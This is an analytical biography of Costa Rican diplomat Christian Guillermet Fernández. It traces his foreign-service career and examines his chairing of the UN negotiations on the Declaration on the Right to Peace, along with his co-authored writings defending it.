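# Christian Guillermet Fernández: career and public positions of a Costa Rican diplomat

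## His career from the ombudsman's office to the foreign ministry's senior posts

Christian Guillermet Fernández, born in San José in November 1963, is a Costa Rican career diplomat who has worked mostly on the United Nations and human rights. He is best known for chairing the UN negotiations on a declaration on the right to peace from 2013 to 2015. After some 27 years in less visible jobs, he served from April 2020 to June 2023 as vice minister for multilateral affairs, the deputy foreign minister responsible for Costa Rica's work in international organisations. Later in 2023 he became the country's ambassador to the UN in Geneva.

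He spent many of those years in permanent missions, which are in effect embassies to the UN. Their diplomats speak and vote for their government, negotiate texts and report home. Costa Rica has one mission in New York, where the General Assembly and the Security Council meet, and one in Geneva, where the UN does most of its human rights work. The ambassador who heads a mission is called the Permanent Representative, and the deputy is second in rank.

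The Human Rights Council, which meets in Geneva, is a body of 47 elected member states that debates and adopts resolutions on human rights. In early 2006, the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR, 2006) reported that states in New York were still negotiating over the new Council, which was to replace the Commission on Human Rights. OHCHR's staff are international civil servants who work for the UN, not for any government. Guillermet has worked for both the UN and his country's government.

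The Council can assign the drafting of a new declaration to an open-ended working group, meaning one that every UN member state may join. The group elects a Chairperson-Rapporteur, who runs its meetings and reports on them to the Council. Guillermet's group dealt with the right to peace, the claim that there is a human right to live in peace. Governments disagree about whether international law contains such a right and whether it would belong to individuals or peoples.

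The table below lists his posts up to early 2020. Most of the dates come from official biographies, mainly the UN Information Service in Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Costa Rica Presents Credentials* (2023). The biographies contradict each other about 2006 to 2009, so for those years the table relies on documents written at the time.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 1993–1998 | Ombudsman's Office, San José |
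| 1998 | Entry into the foreign service |
| Before August 2007 | OHCHR, in Geneva and in Santiago, Chile |
| By August 2007 to at least May 2008 | Director general of foreign policy |
| 2009 | Deputy Permanent Representative in New York and political coordinator on the Security Council |
| 2010–2015 | Deputy Permanent Representative in Geneva |
| July 2015–September 2016 | Deputy director general of foreign policy |
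| 2016–July 2018 | Director general of foreign policy |
| 2019–2020 | Deputy Permanent Representative in New York |

### The Ombudsman's Office and the first years abroad

The Ombudsman's Office, or Defensoría de los Habitantes, was new when Guillermet joined it. The Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley de la Defensoría de los Habitantes de la República* requires it to protect the rights and interests of the country's inhabitants. It checks whether public bodies respect the constitution, the laws, the treaties that Costa Rica has signed and, more unusually, morality. It also teaches people about their rights. Residents came to it about electricity bills, hospital queues, police abuse and polluted rivers. The Defensoría de los Habitantes' *Informe Anual 1994-1995* (1995) counted 17,443 matters in the first nineteen months, from October 1993 to April 1995. About 63% were requests for advice,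 which staff answered without opening a case.

A staff list in the same annual report shows that on 30 April 1995 Guillermet was one of fourteen people with the post of *escribiente*, or clerk. Six of the fourteen were lawyers, so the title probably understates the work, but the list doesn't describe his duties. The first ombudsman, Rodrigo Alberto Carazo, held office from 1993 to 1997 and later headed Costa Rica's mission in New York, according to the United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of Costa Rica Presents Credentials*. Guillermet also worked under him there.

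The staff list is also the most specific evidence about his education. It gives his profession as *relacionista internacional*, a specialist in international relations. His official biographies all have some version of "studied law and international relations", without naming a degree or university. *Academic activity and list of publications*, his own CV from about 2015, describes his articles in great detail but is no more specific about his education. The format of UN biographies does not explain the omission, since the notice on Carazo names his degrees and both his universities. Guillermet may have qualified in international relations, since the 1995 list calls others lawyers but not him, though this is a guess from one word.

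He entered the foreign service in 1998. The official biographies list no post or country for the next eight years. The next entry is OHCHR, where he worked in Geneva and in Santiago. In Santiago he was regional representative *ad interim* (acting), though his own CV omits the *ad interim*. A regional representative deals with governments and regional bodies across several countries on the High Commissioner's behalf. OHCHR was putting more weight on such work at the time. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* on regional human rights arrangements described a new push in 2005 and 2006, and described the regional approach as especially useful in countries where OHCHR had no office.

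### Where he was from 2006 to 2008

According to a 2023 account by the UN Information Service in Geneva, Guillermet was at OHCHR from 2006 to 2008 and then went to New York. According to Building Bridges' *Christian Guillermet*, a speaker's biography on a conference website, he left OHCHR earlier, served as director general of foreign policy from 2006 to 2008, and reached New York in 2009. The two sources therefore disagree on whether he spent those two years as a UN official or as one of the most senior officials in Costa Rica's foreign ministry.

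Documents from the time favour the second account. On 8 August 2007 an American diplomat delivered a note to Guillermet, whom US Embassy San José's *Costa Rica Will Support Gaer Candidacy* (2007) identifies as "Director General of the Foreign Policy Office". The embassy's *Costa Rica to Vote Against Cuba Embargo Resolution* (2007) gives him the same title on 30 October. In May 2008 Moya Mena interviewed him as the ministry's director of foreign policy for a University of Costa Rica bulletin, in *Dos años de política exterior de las Administración Arias* (2008).

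The CV of a fellow diplomat, G77's *Alejandro Solano Ortiz*, seems to contradict this, but its date for his promotion is probably about a year out. Solano was the ministry's deputy director of foreign policy from January 2007, and the CV has him take over as director general in January 2008, four months before Moya Mena's interview. However, US Embassy San José's *Costa Rica and Venezuela to Exchange New Ambassadors* (2008) shows that he was still deputy director when he spoke to the embassy on 5 June 2008. The embassy's *WHA/CEN Deputy Director's Visit to Cost Rica* (2009) describes him as the "new" director on 11 February 2009, so the handover fell between those two dates.

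Guillermet's move to New York fits this timing. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General concerning the credentials of the alternate representative* (2009) records that Costa Rica's ambassador wrote to the UN in March 2009 to appoint him alternate representative on the Security Council. The letter is dated 26 March and the report about it 23 March, so one date must be a misprint. The 2023 notice has him in New York from 2008 to 2009. Costa Rica sat on the Council in those years, and whoever compiled the notice may have mistaken them for the years of his posting.

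His starting date as director general is harder to establish. José Joaquín Chaverri had the job in August 2005, when American diplomats consulted him for US Embassy San José's *Chavez Social Charter Event*. Guillermet served in the government of President Óscar Arias, who took office in May 2006, so he may have started that year, but the earliest firm date is August 2007. He most likely worked at OHCHR first, left by the summer of 2007 at the latest, and then ran the foreign policy department until late 2008 or early 2009. The 2023 notice omits this first directorship, but Cadmus' *Christian Guillermet-Fernández*, an earlier biography from his Geneva years, includes it.

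Most public information about his career comes from biographies of this kind. They are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the same phrases recur in them and several that agree may amount to one source. They can also spread mistakes. When Solano became ambassador in Vienna, the UN Information Service (2018) repeated his mistaken 2008 date, noting that its information came from the protocol service, which handles ambassadors' paperwork. The only evidence from the time for Guillermet's posts before 2010 is the 1995 staff list, the American cables, Moya Mena's interview and the letter of March 2009.

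### Director general and the Security Council

The interview with Moya Mena gives the best picture of what a director general did. Guillermet answered for nearly all of Costa Rican diplomacy, including regular talks with Nicaragua and Panama, an agreement then under negotiation with the European Union, planned embassies in Cairo and India, and the ministry's use of computers to replace nine in ten international telephone calls. He was frank that the ministry had trouble measuring its own success. The national development plan contained goals such as repositioning Costa Rica among the nations, and some initiatives were measured by the number of speeches. Guillermet preferred to cite the government's decisions to take Costa Rica off the list of countries backing the invasion of Iraq, move its embassy in Israel from Jerusalem to Tel Aviv, and open relations with China.

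Foreign embassies also brought him routine requests. In its note of August 2007, the American embassy asked Costa Rica to support Felice Gaer's re-election to the UN committee that monitors the treaty against torture, and the ministry agreed. According to the October cable, Guillermet told the embassy that Costa Rica would vote, "as in past years", against the General Assembly's resolution on the US embargo of Cuba. The yearly resolution calls for an end to the embargo, so a vote against it would have meant siding with Washington. Yet seven months later he assured Moya Mena that Costa Rica had always opposed the embargo. The embassy may have mistaken a vote against the embargo for a vote against the resolution.

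Costa Rica held one of the Security Council's ten elected seats in 2008 and 2009, and Guillermet defended its policy there before he went to carry it out. He told Moya Mena that the delegation acted on principle, chiefly human rights, the protection of civilians and the fight against impunity. Costa Rica wanted the Council to make more use of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities, through resolutions that bind all states. He also took some pride in a small procedural change that let countries concerned by a resolution speak ahead of the five permanent members, instead of waiting as custom had required. When the permanent five had already "cooked" a text among themselves, he said, Costa Rica still asked for a reference to human rights, even though it knew the request would fail.

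A small country with a two-year seat and no veto can reasonably work this way, but it should not expect to win many votes. Arias's main proposal, the Costa Rican Consensus, called for donor countries and international lenders to reward states that spent less on arms and more on social needs. It made no progress. The Tico Times' *C.R. Faces Final Year on Security Council* (2009) reported that the proposal had topped Ambassador Jorge Urbina's list a year earlier and had stalled partly because both donors and recipients disliked conditions on aid. Guillermet had been more hopeful in May 2008, when he cited support from Chile and the Scandinavian countries. But he conceded that the link to military spending was both the idea's great strength and its great weakness, since armed forces have political influence almost everywhere. Luis Guillermo Solís, a political scientist who became Costa Rica's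 president in 2014, wrote in the same bulletin that the proposal had met with little enthusiasm in global forums.

Guillermet joined the delegation for the rest of the term as deputy Permanent Representative and political coordinator. Each Council member has a political coordinator, a diplomat who follows the whole agenda rather than one region or crisis. The coordinators work out the month's programme and try to settle procedural disputes before the ambassadors meet. The job requires knowing the government's position on every issue, and Guillermet was an obvious choice because he had just run the foreign policy department. None of his biographies mentions a resolution or crisis that he handled, so his part in the Council's work remains unknown.

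### Geneva, San José and New York again

He then served as deputy in Geneva from 2010 to 2015, the longest posting recorded in his biographies before the vice ministry. There he chaired all three sessions of the working group on the right to peace, according to Eruditio's *Christian Guillermet-Fernández*, and began to publish on the subject.

In July 2015 he returned to San José as deputy director general of foreign policy, and in 2016 he became director general, according to *Christian Guillermet-Fernández*, a biography from the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC). He had held the same job eight years before. Solís was now president, and Solano, Guillermet's former deputy, outranked him as deputy minister of foreign affairs. There is no interview like the one from 2008 for this second term, and the biographies give his title and dates but don't describe his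 work in the post.

He left the directorship in July 2018, two months after Solís's presidency ended. The biographies again list nothing until 2019, when he returned to New York as deputy Permanent Representative, this time under Carazo, the former ombudsman. He stayed until April 2020, when he became vice minister.

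## Chairing the UN negotiations on a right to peace, 2013 to 2015

On 5 July 2012 the Human Rights Council set up an open-ended working group to negotiate a UN declaration on the right to peace. It did so through Resolution 20/15, which passed by 34 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to the Council's *Promotion of the right to peace* (2012). The United States cast the only vote against, and every abstaining state except India was European. Costa Rica voted in favour, so Guillermet, then its deputy ambassador in Geneva, would act as neutral chair of a process his own government had supported.

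The Council's Advisory Committee, a body of experts, had finished a draft declaration that spring, and the resolution made it the basis of the group's talks. But the resolution also required the group to work "without prejudging relevant past, present and future views and proposals". Some delegations later treated that phrase as permission to replace the experts' draft.

The 14 articles of that draft, set out in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee* (2012), covered disarmament, refugees, peacekeeping, private security companies and climate change. The draft would have given individuals a right to refuse military service on grounds of conscience and soldiers a right to disobey plainly unlawful orders. The Council had asked for a declaration on the right of *peoples* to peace, but the Advisory Committee extended the right to individuals.

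Supporters argued that the right already existed, citing the General Assembly's 1984 Declaration on the Right of Peoples to Peace and a human rights declaration that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted in November 2012. Both are soft law, which carries political weight but does not bind states. Opponents replied that peace is a goal that governments can best reach by enforcing existing human rights. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Open-ended Inter-Governmental Working Group* (2013), they also feared that a stand-alone right would undermine the UN Charter, which allows states to use force in cases such as self-defence.

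### The first session, February 2013

The regional groups had settled on Guillermet by late November 2012, and he held three informal meetings before the session began. On 18 February 2013 the working group elected him chair by acclamation, after Ecuador nominated him on behalf of the Latin American and Caribbean states. Some delegations then announced that they would not negotiate on the text, and that nobody should take their absence from the talks as acceptance.

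Guillermet asked the group only to read the experts' draft article by article over four days, so that he could collect objections without anyone redrafting the text. He said that silence on a point did not necessarily mean consensus and that "nothing will be agreed upon until everything is agreed upon". Under this rule, a state could accept one paragraph provisionally and still reject the whole text, which probably made it easier for the sceptics to keep taking part.

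The reading went badly for the experts' draft. Many delegations wanted to delete the article on conscientious objection, and several objected to a right to resist "dictatorial domination". Others argued that disarmament, refugees and peacekeeping belonged to other UN bodies. The report rarely names the speakers, but some critics evidently supported a right to peace, since they complained that the draft left out terrorism and departed from the 1984 declaration. Peace education was one of the few subjects with broad support.

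At the end of the first session, Guillermet recommended a second and asked the Council to let him consult governments and write a new text. The Council agreed in June 2013, and from then on states negotiated over his draft.

### His own text, 2014

He spent much of the following year consulting governments, non-governmental organisations, international bodies and legal experts. In May 2014 he sent the group a letter listing the points on which he thought all delegations agreed. *The General Assembly adopts the Declaration on the Right to Peace*, an article he later wrote with his regular co-author David Fernández Puyana, reproduces the list. Most of the points are uncontroversial: the declaration should be short, rest on international law and add something to human rights. In the last and much sharper point, he wrote that many concepts in the experts' draft were new and unclear, and risked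 turning the process into an "unproductive, futile and frivolous exercise".

Guillermet's text went out on 24 June 2014, six days before the session. It had four articles instead of 14, and he took much of the preamble from earlier UN documents. It left out conscientious objection, private armies and disarmament. Guillermet called himself a facilitator, and in 2015 he insisted that the next version was not the "Chairperson's text" either. This understated his role. The proposals came from states, but he decided which of them had a chance of consensus.

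The second session ran from 30 June to 4 July 2014. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental working group* (2014), the group went through Guillermet's text twice, the second time with delegations' amendments on a screen. One delegation reconsidered its position and said it was ready to negotiate. Supporters of the right were less happy, and some warned that the group was about to fall behind what the UN had already agreed. Guillermet declined to produce a compromise text on the spot and instead published a compilation of everyone's proposals. The group formally welcomed his approach, and in September the Council gave it five more days to finish.

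### April 2015: no consensus

The last session opened on 20 April 2015, after another round of consultations and another draft. Guillermet told delegations that agreement was now their responsibility. They read most of the text twice but read Article 1, which dealt with the right itself, only once. On the final day, at their request, he proposed a new version. Sixteen of its 36 preamble paragraphs contained square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. The disputed subjects included terrorism, foreign occupation and the root causes of conflict. The group never formally discussed the four articles of this version.

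In his conclusions, printed in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental working group* (2015), Guillermet acknowledged that "such an agreement could not be reached". He recommended that the Council assess whether the international community could develop the right to peace "in a consensual manner at this point in time". He had asked for another session in both of his earlier reports but did not do so this time, and he told the group that he could not commit to continuing.

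All three reports contain warm praise for the chair, but he was also the rapporteur, so the praise is weak evidence. The sceptics' behaviour is better evidence that his method had some effect. In 2013 some delegations refused to negotiate. In 2015, by his and Fernández Puyana's account, the United States, the European Union, Australia, Iran, Egypt and four other states jointly drafted Article 2, which lists what governments should do to build peace.

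### The versions of Article 1

Article 1 changed more than any other part of the text, because every version had to take some position on whether the right existed.

| Version | Article 1 |
|---|---|
| Advisory Committee, April 2012 | "Individuals and peoples have a right to peace" |
| Guillermet, June 2014 | Everyone is entitled to the promotion, protection and respect of all human rights, "in particular the right to life", in a context of peace and development |
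| Guillermet, March 2015 | Everyone is entitled to enjoy peace and security, human rights and development |
| Guillermet, 24 April 2015 | "Everyone has the right to enjoy peace such that security is maintained", with human rights protected and development realised |
| Guillermet, 21 September 2015 | Everyone is "[entitled] to enjoy peace", with human rights protected and development realised |
| Adopted text, 2016 | "Everyone has the right to enjoy peace", with human rights protected and development realised |

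The experts' version gave supporters the right they wanted and extended it to individuals, although some supporters thought only peoples could hold it. The June 2014 version moved nearly all the way to the opponents' position. It entitled people to human rights, which nobody disputed, and treated peace only as part of the context. Guillermet chose the right to life because everyone agreed on it. Supporters kept the words "right to peace" in the title, but the title was in brackets, meaning that it had not been agreed.

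In March 2015 he partly reversed course with an article that listed peace among the things to which everyone was entitled. Supporters could count this as a gain, although opponents had still kept out the word "right". The article was based on what the UN calls its three pillars: peace and security, development, and human rights. Delegations asked how an entitlement differed legally from a right.

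Guillermet explained the entitlement in two ways. When he introduced the article, he said the entitlement was a guarantee of access to the benefits of the three pillars, which one could interpret as "an aspiration, an obligation or a privilege". When delegations pressed him, he said that the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights used the notion for rights that states were to realise progressively. That treaty lets governments achieve rights such as education and health care over time, as their resources allow. The two explanations don't fit together well, because an aspiration binds nobody, whereas the covenant's guarantees are binding even if states fulfil them slowly. The ambiguity may have been deliberate, but a government that denied any right to peace had little reason to find the second explanation reassuring.

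The April version came from Indonesia, which had adapted it from ASEAN's declaration. India, Malaysia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Venezuela backed it. Supporters regained the word "right", while the sceptics got only the softer wording of a right to *enjoy* peace, along with the references to security, human rights and development.

After the session a large group of states asked Guillermet to try once more. Even the United States, which had voted against creating the working group, joined the European Union in drafting a proposal for a final two-day meeting, but the Council ran out of time to consider it. He negotiated with delegations one by one from June to September, and *Analysis and Assessment of the Right to Peace* (Guillermet-Fernández and Fernández Puyana, 2016) describes how he removed the brackets. Sometimes he deleted the disputed words, such as "root causes" and a call for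 "substantial" resources, which the United States disliked. In other cases he found a precedent. When Australia, Canada and the United States objected to a Palestinian paragraph on peoples under foreign occupation, he showed them similar language in the UN's 1999 declaration on a culture of peace and rearranged the paragraph to begin with that phrase, and they accepted it.

His last text, presented on 21 September 2015, changed the "right" back into an entitlement and dropped the reference to security. He also added an opening paragraph, based on a Costa Rican proposal, acknowledging that some countries regarded the declaration's contents as a right to peace. Western governments could accept this, but Egypt and Indonesia could not, because a human right that exists only in some countries is not universal.

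Guillermet told the states that they could accept the text or reject it entirely. Russia was ready to accept it, and India and Uruguay called it the minimum everyone might agree on. The United States, the European Union, Australia, Britain and South Korea said they could join a consensus on everything except the title and the notion of entitlement in Article 1. Guillermet had used the word for entitlement to avoid the word "right".

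In their article, Guillermet Fernández and Fernández Puyana attribute the failure exclusively to the declaration's title and Article 1, but they also report that Iran refused to join a consensus on a paragraph that named treaties against terrorism. More importantly, the title and Article 1 would determine whether the declaration recognised the right to peace. The negotiators had agreed on nearly everything else, but they had not resolved the dispute of 2012.

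### The objections from civil society

Many non-governmental organisations thought that Guillermet was conceding too much. In May 2013, about a hundred of them had asked the Council to endorse and strengthen the experts' draft (UN Human Rights Council, *Joint written statement*, 2013). They wanted the draft to refer to a *human* right to peace and to name individuals, peoples, minorities and humankind as its holders.

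They were disappointed by the draft of June 2014, which in their view did little to establish the right and failed to define it. They asked for disarmament, conscientious objection, military spending and the rights of victims to be put back in the text. In April 2015 some of them called for a genuine negotiation that would develop the law, not a political declaration. They also warned that "security" could mean national security, which a government might use to limit the right. Some governments also regretted the lack of progress towards codifying the right.

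Guillermet did not deny that his text lacked a definition. He said that it set out the elements of the right that the Council had already identified, and that a declaration by consensus would be "a first step towards building and codifying the right to peace". He and Fernández Puyana later wrote that a declaration that many states opposed would have very little effect, and compared it to the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning, which 34 states had voted against.

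The critics were right about the legal content, because it is hard to show that a government has violated a right if the text doesn't settle what the right requires or who must provide it. But the experts' draft was not a realistic alternative after February 2013, by which time states on both sides had rejected parts of it. According to Guillermet and Fernández Puyana, no state asked to return to that draft in the Council's debates of September 2014 and September 2015. Some campaigners also lowered their demands. In September 2015 a network of organisations asked for a declaration of the human right to peace "or at least" the right to enjoy peace.

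Guillermet's reply was weaker where he assumed that concessions would eventually lead to consensus. They did not, and the Council later adopted much of the compromise text by a divided vote.

### Adoption by vote, 2016

In October 2015 the Council voted 33 to 12, with 2 abstentions, to hold a fourth session. The European Union objected that the third was supposed to be the last. The fourth session apparently never took place, since Guillermet's later account mentions only three.

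Instead, Cuba took the declaration directly to the Council, according to *The Human Rights Council adopts the Declaration on the Right to Peace* (2016), an IPS opinion article by Guillermet and Fernández Puyana. Costa Rica was among the co-sponsors. The UN Human Rights Council's *Declaration on the Right to Peace* (2016) records that resolution 32/28 passed on 1 July 2016 by 34 votes to 9, with 4 abstentions. Britain, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Latvia, Slovenia, Macedonia and South Korea voted against. Albania, Georgia, Portugal and Switzerland abstained. The United States was no longer a member of the Council.

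Most of the preamble came from Guillermet's September 2015 text, but the changes favoured supporters of a right to peace. "Right to Peace" stayed in the title, and Article 1 again recognised a "right". The text no longer included the opening paragraph that had troubled Egypt and Indonesia or the list of terrorism treaties Iran had objected to. A new paragraph condemned attempts to break up a state's territory. Once consensus was no longer possible, the sponsors had less reason to keep concessions they disliked.

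The other articles changed less. Article 2 still provided that states should promote equality, justice and the rule of law and guarantee freedom from fear and want, but it no longer mentioned moderation, tolerance or friendship. Article 3, on implementation, now singled out UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. A new Article 4 promoted peace education and gave a role to the University for Peace, based in Costa Rica. The last article still required the declaration to be interpreted in line with the UN Charter.

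The General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights, approved the declaration on 18 November 2016. The full Assembly adopted it on 19 December as resolution 71/189, by 131 votes to 34, with 19 abstentions. In the committee, the European Union praised the working group as a model of open dialogue but repeated its legal objections. It said that states had not agreed on what peace meant, who would hold the right or who would have the duty to uphold it, and that the text might conflict with the UN Charter. The EU added that the absence of peace cannot excuse a failure to respect human rights.

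The United States opposed a collective right to peace because it thought such a right would alter existing human rights, and Japan called recognition premature. Iran, by contrast, complained that the declaration did not address weapons of mass destruction.

Guillermet, writing with Fernández Puyana, credits his own approach with persuading a number of Western states to abstain on the subject for the first time. The declaration drew 34 votes against, while earlier Assembly resolutions on peace and human rights had regularly drawn about 53. This gives the claim some support, although the earlier resolutions contained different demands.

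In January 2016 the two authors had warned against adopting a declaration that important regional groups opposed. They wrote that this would be a "step backwards" and that it would be the first UN declaration on peace to pass against so many states. After the vote, they presented the declaration as fulfilling a long-standing human aspiration and quoted an Italian newspaper article on the value of dissent in a democracy. They still hoped for broader agreement later. In June 2017 the UN Human Rights Council voted to hold a workshop on putting the declaration into practice. Its *Promotion of the right to peace* (2017) records a similar split, with 32 in favour, 11 against and 4 abstentions.

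## His writing on the right to peace

Guillermet began publishing on the right to peace while chairing the negotiations and continued for about a year after the General Assembly's December 2016 vote. He wrote nearly all of this work with David Fernández Puyana, the working group's legal assistant, who was based at Costa Rica's mission in Geneva.

Guillermet Fernández and Fernández Puyana (2014) set out the core of their argument in a paper for the Peace Studies Association of Japan. *The 70th Anniversary of the creation of the United Nations* appeared in the journal *Cadmus* in April 2015, around the time of the working group's last session. The journal *Eruditio* published one of their articles in January 2016 and another in 2017, after the General Assembly had adopted the declaration. *In Pursuit of Broad Agreements in the Future Development of the Declaration* (2017) appeared in the Polish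 journal *Przegląd Strategiczny*. Their longest work is a book, *The Right to Peace: Past, Present and Future*, published in San José in November 2017 with a contribution by the Spanish singer Miguel Bosé.

In their second *Eruditio* article, Guillermet-Fernández and Fernández Puyana listed 28 articles, chapters and blog posts, a few of them still forthcoming. Guillermet wrote none of the 28 alone, and four have a third author, Donna J. Perry. The list overstates their output because one article appears twice, under two journals, and whole passages recur across pieces. The main works don't show which of the two men wrote what, so the argument has to be credited to both.

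The book is hardly neutral. Costa Rica's foreign minister, then Guillermet's superior, wrote one of its forewords, and campaigners for the declaration wrote others. Mona Zulficar, who led the drafting of the experts' 2012 text, wrote the prologue.

### The 1984 declaration and the move to individuals

The two authors start from the Declaration on the Right of Peoples to Peace, which Mongolia proposed and the General Assembly adopted in November 1984 by 92 votes to none, with 34 abstentions. It proclaims that the peoples of the planet have a "sacred right to peace" and that each state has a fundamental obligation to preserve it. States are supposed to do this by working to remove the threat of war, above all nuclear war, renouncing force and settling disputes peacefully.

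Guillermet and Fernández Puyana found this inadequate as a statement of human rights. The duties largely repeat Article 2 of the UN Charter, which governs how states treat one another, and the declaration doesn't set out what individuals can expect from their own government. They saw the same pattern in national law, where by their count seven constitutions mentioned a right to peace and only Peru's connected it with human rights.

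Fernández Puyana went further at a meeting with non-governmental organisations in February 2015. According to the *Cadmus* article, he said that states were the main holders of the peoples' right to peace. That contradicts the 1984 wording, in which states owe the duty. He may have meant that in practice only a government can invoke the rules against force on its people's behalf.

The 1984 concept also posed a political problem. In the book, Guillermet and Fernández Puyana trace it to the socialist doctrine of peaceful coexistence, under which states renounce war and stay out of each other's affairs. They also wrote an article on the subject, *Past and Present of the Peace Agenda within the United Nations* (2017). This history helps to explain why Western governments never came to favour a right of peoples. Andrea Cofelice shows in *Right to Peace* that UN texts on a culture of peace usually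 pass without a vote or by large majorities, while those that treat peace as a right of peoples pass by narrower majorities.

The authors also had a legal reason for turning to individuals. The Security Council deals with threats to peace, whereas the Human Rights Council has a mandate to protect human rights, so in their view it could address peace only through a human right that states already recognised. Naming individuals was not entirely new. International Law Blog's *The Universal Declaration of Human Rights at 70* (2018) notes that a UN declaration of 1978 had affirmed a right to life in peace for individuals, states and all mankind, six years before the General Assembly proclaimed a right of peoples to peace.

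### From the right to life to a right to enjoy peace

The argument begins with the right to life because every government accepts it and because war violates it on a massive scale. The *Cadmus* paper calls it the supreme human right, without which the others would mean nothing.

Guillermet and Fernández Puyana connect the right to life with peace through existing UN texts. A 1978 UN declaration gave every nation and every human being an "inherent right to life in peace". In 1982 the Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, stated that efforts to avert war were the most important condition and guarantee for the right to life. Guillermet and Fernández Puyana concluded that the UN had no need to "re-invent the wheel", since governments could develop the right to life, which everyone accepted, instead of creating a new right that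 many rejected.

They use "living in peace" to mean the absence of armed conflict, an end to structural violence (the harm that economic and social inequality does to people), and respect for all human rights without discrimination. The last two conditions bring development and human rights into the argument, completing the UN's three pillars. Governments would have to take measures so that people could live in a "natural and dignified manner".

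Guillermet-Fernández and Fernández Puyana conceded in January 2016 that no universal custom recognised the right to peace. A custom binds states when they generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. Western governments had opposed this right since 1984. The two writers therefore put great weight on consensus, because a declaration that every government could accept would provide a basis for future law, even if it left the hardest questions open.

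Their plan for reaching such a consensus undermines this step. Guillermet and Fernández Puyana recommend vague language on the disputed points and statements in which governments explain their positions. Their model is the 1974 declaration on a New International Economic Order, a programme for fairer economic relations between rich and poor countries. The General Assembly adopted the declaration without a vote, although 38 delegates made statements setting out their disagreements.

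The method can produce a text, but the paper notes that lawyers could use such statements as evidence that no custom exists. A declaration agreed in this way would therefore do little to create the missing legal belief. The 1974 programme is also a discouraging precedent, because governments never carried out most of it.

The paper also quotes Juliet's "What's in a name?" to argue that the declaration's title need not prevent agreement. But Romeo's name causes great trouble in the play, and governments had legal reasons to care about the word "right".

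### What the argument adds to existing law

Linking peace to the right to life adds very little. The authors themselves note that the General Assembly had connected the two by 1978 and the Human Rights Committee by 1982. They say the "added value" of a new declaration is that it brings in human rights and development. But other UN treaties and declarations already cover both, and attaching them to the right to life does not give anyone a new claim.

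The 2016 declaration does not mention the right to life. Article 1 of Guillermet's 2014 draft did, but the words no longer appeared there in 2015. The second *Eruditio* article nevertheless finds a link to that right in the last paragraph of the preamble, which mentions only practising tolerance and learning to live together in peace.

The 2017 book also defends the new wording with a sentence adapted from one Guillermet co-wrote in 2014. The earlier sentence said that the right to *life in peace* had a closer link to human rights than "the so called right to peace". The book's version is almost the same, but its subject is the right to *enjoy* peace, human rights and development.

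It is also doubtful that a right "to enjoy peace" creates a duty that anyone can be held to. Article 2 lists what states "should" do. The authors read Article 3 as placing responsibility on human beings, states, the UN, its agencies, international organisations and civil society. With so many parties responsible, a victim of war would struggle to show which of them had broken the declaration, or how. Some supporters did not want enforcement. According to the *Cadmus* article, Russia said in January 2015 that it saw the declaration as an expression of political will and expected no monitoring.

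*Remembering Peace in a Time of War*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, describes the right to peace as "among the least specified and the most ignored human rights". Neither legal theory nor state practice has settled what the right includes or who has a duty to fulfil it. Many therefore see it as a "manifesto" right, which nobody can claim or enforce.

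The paper's best answer is a comparison with Article 28 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which entitles everyone to a social and international order in which their rights can be fully realised. During the drafting in the 1940s, Ecuador objected that no individual could effectively claim such an order, and Norway objected that the article conferred no specific right. The drafters kept it anyway. The legal scholar Asbjørn Eide later defended it as a vision that states should pursue with determination, although they would achieve it only gradually and in part.

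On this view, a declaration can usefully state a goal without giving anyone a claim. That is a reasonable defence of the text, but making it means conceding the critics' main point. The authors come close to doing so themselves. Using a dictionary definition of "enjoyment", they write that peace in Article 1 can be either a right or "an aspiration or privilege".

Enforceable duties do exist elsewhere, in constitutions and treaties, which a General Assembly declaration cannot replace. In 2018 the International Association of Democratic Lawyers, which had campaigned for the declaration, reported that some Japanese courts had accepted that individuals have a right to live in peace and might obtain a remedy if it is violated. The preamble of Japan's constitution refers to that right. During the 2016 General Assembly debate, Costa Rica joined a statement by Liechtenstein that urged states to ratify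 the International Criminal Court's amendments on the crime of aggression. Those amendments make individuals criminally responsible for illegal wars.

### Their verdict on the 2016 declaration

In January 2016 the authors warned against a contested declaration, partly by comparing it with the UN's earlier peace declarations of 1978, 1984 and 1999, which no regional group had voted against. In 2017 they repeated this comparison almost word for word but left out the warning. They described the adoption as "a Human Rights Landmark" in the full title of their book *The Adoption of the Declaration on the Right to Peace* (2017), where they credited the declaration with bringing human rights into a notion that had traditionally concerned relations between states.

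The voting record gives their later view some support. Guillermet and Fernández Puyana point out that several Latin American, African and Asian states abstained on the right to peace in the old Commission on Human Rights but later supported it. Costa Rica itself abstained in 2003 and 2005. The right has clearly gained support outside the West, but this does not show that the declaration has changed how any government behaves.

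Tuba Turan (2023), in *The 2016 UN General Assembly Declaration on the Right to Peace*, asks whether putting the declaration into practice is likely to bring sustainable peace within societies, and criticises the text on conceptual and practical grounds. Jun Sasamoto (2026), in *Reframing the Right to Peace*, is more sympathetic to the right, which he thinks could shift the focus of security from states to people. But he describes the declaration as limited and as the result of disputes over individual and collective rights, self-defence and disarmament.

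Guillermet's articles predate both, and they address Sasamoto's point better than Turan's. He and Fernández Puyana had explained that disarmament lacked support among governments in the working group. They said little about whether the declaration reduces violence, beyond remarking in the book that wars had become fewer and that peace movements had helped to discredit war.

Fernández Puyana has since returned to conscientious objection, another subject that Guillermet's drafts left out. *A Missing Piece for Peace* (Wiener and Fernández Puyana, 2024) includes a chapter on it by Michael Wiener, who calls it a "missing link" with the right to peace.

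### The 2018 workshop

Guillermet returned to the subject on 14 June 2018, at the half-day workshop in Geneva that the Human Rights Council had voted to hold. OHCHR's *Summary of the intersessional workshop on the right to peace* (2018) identifies him as Costa Rica's director general of foreign policy and the former chair of the working group. He was therefore assessing a process he had chaired, while representing a government that had co-sponsored the result.

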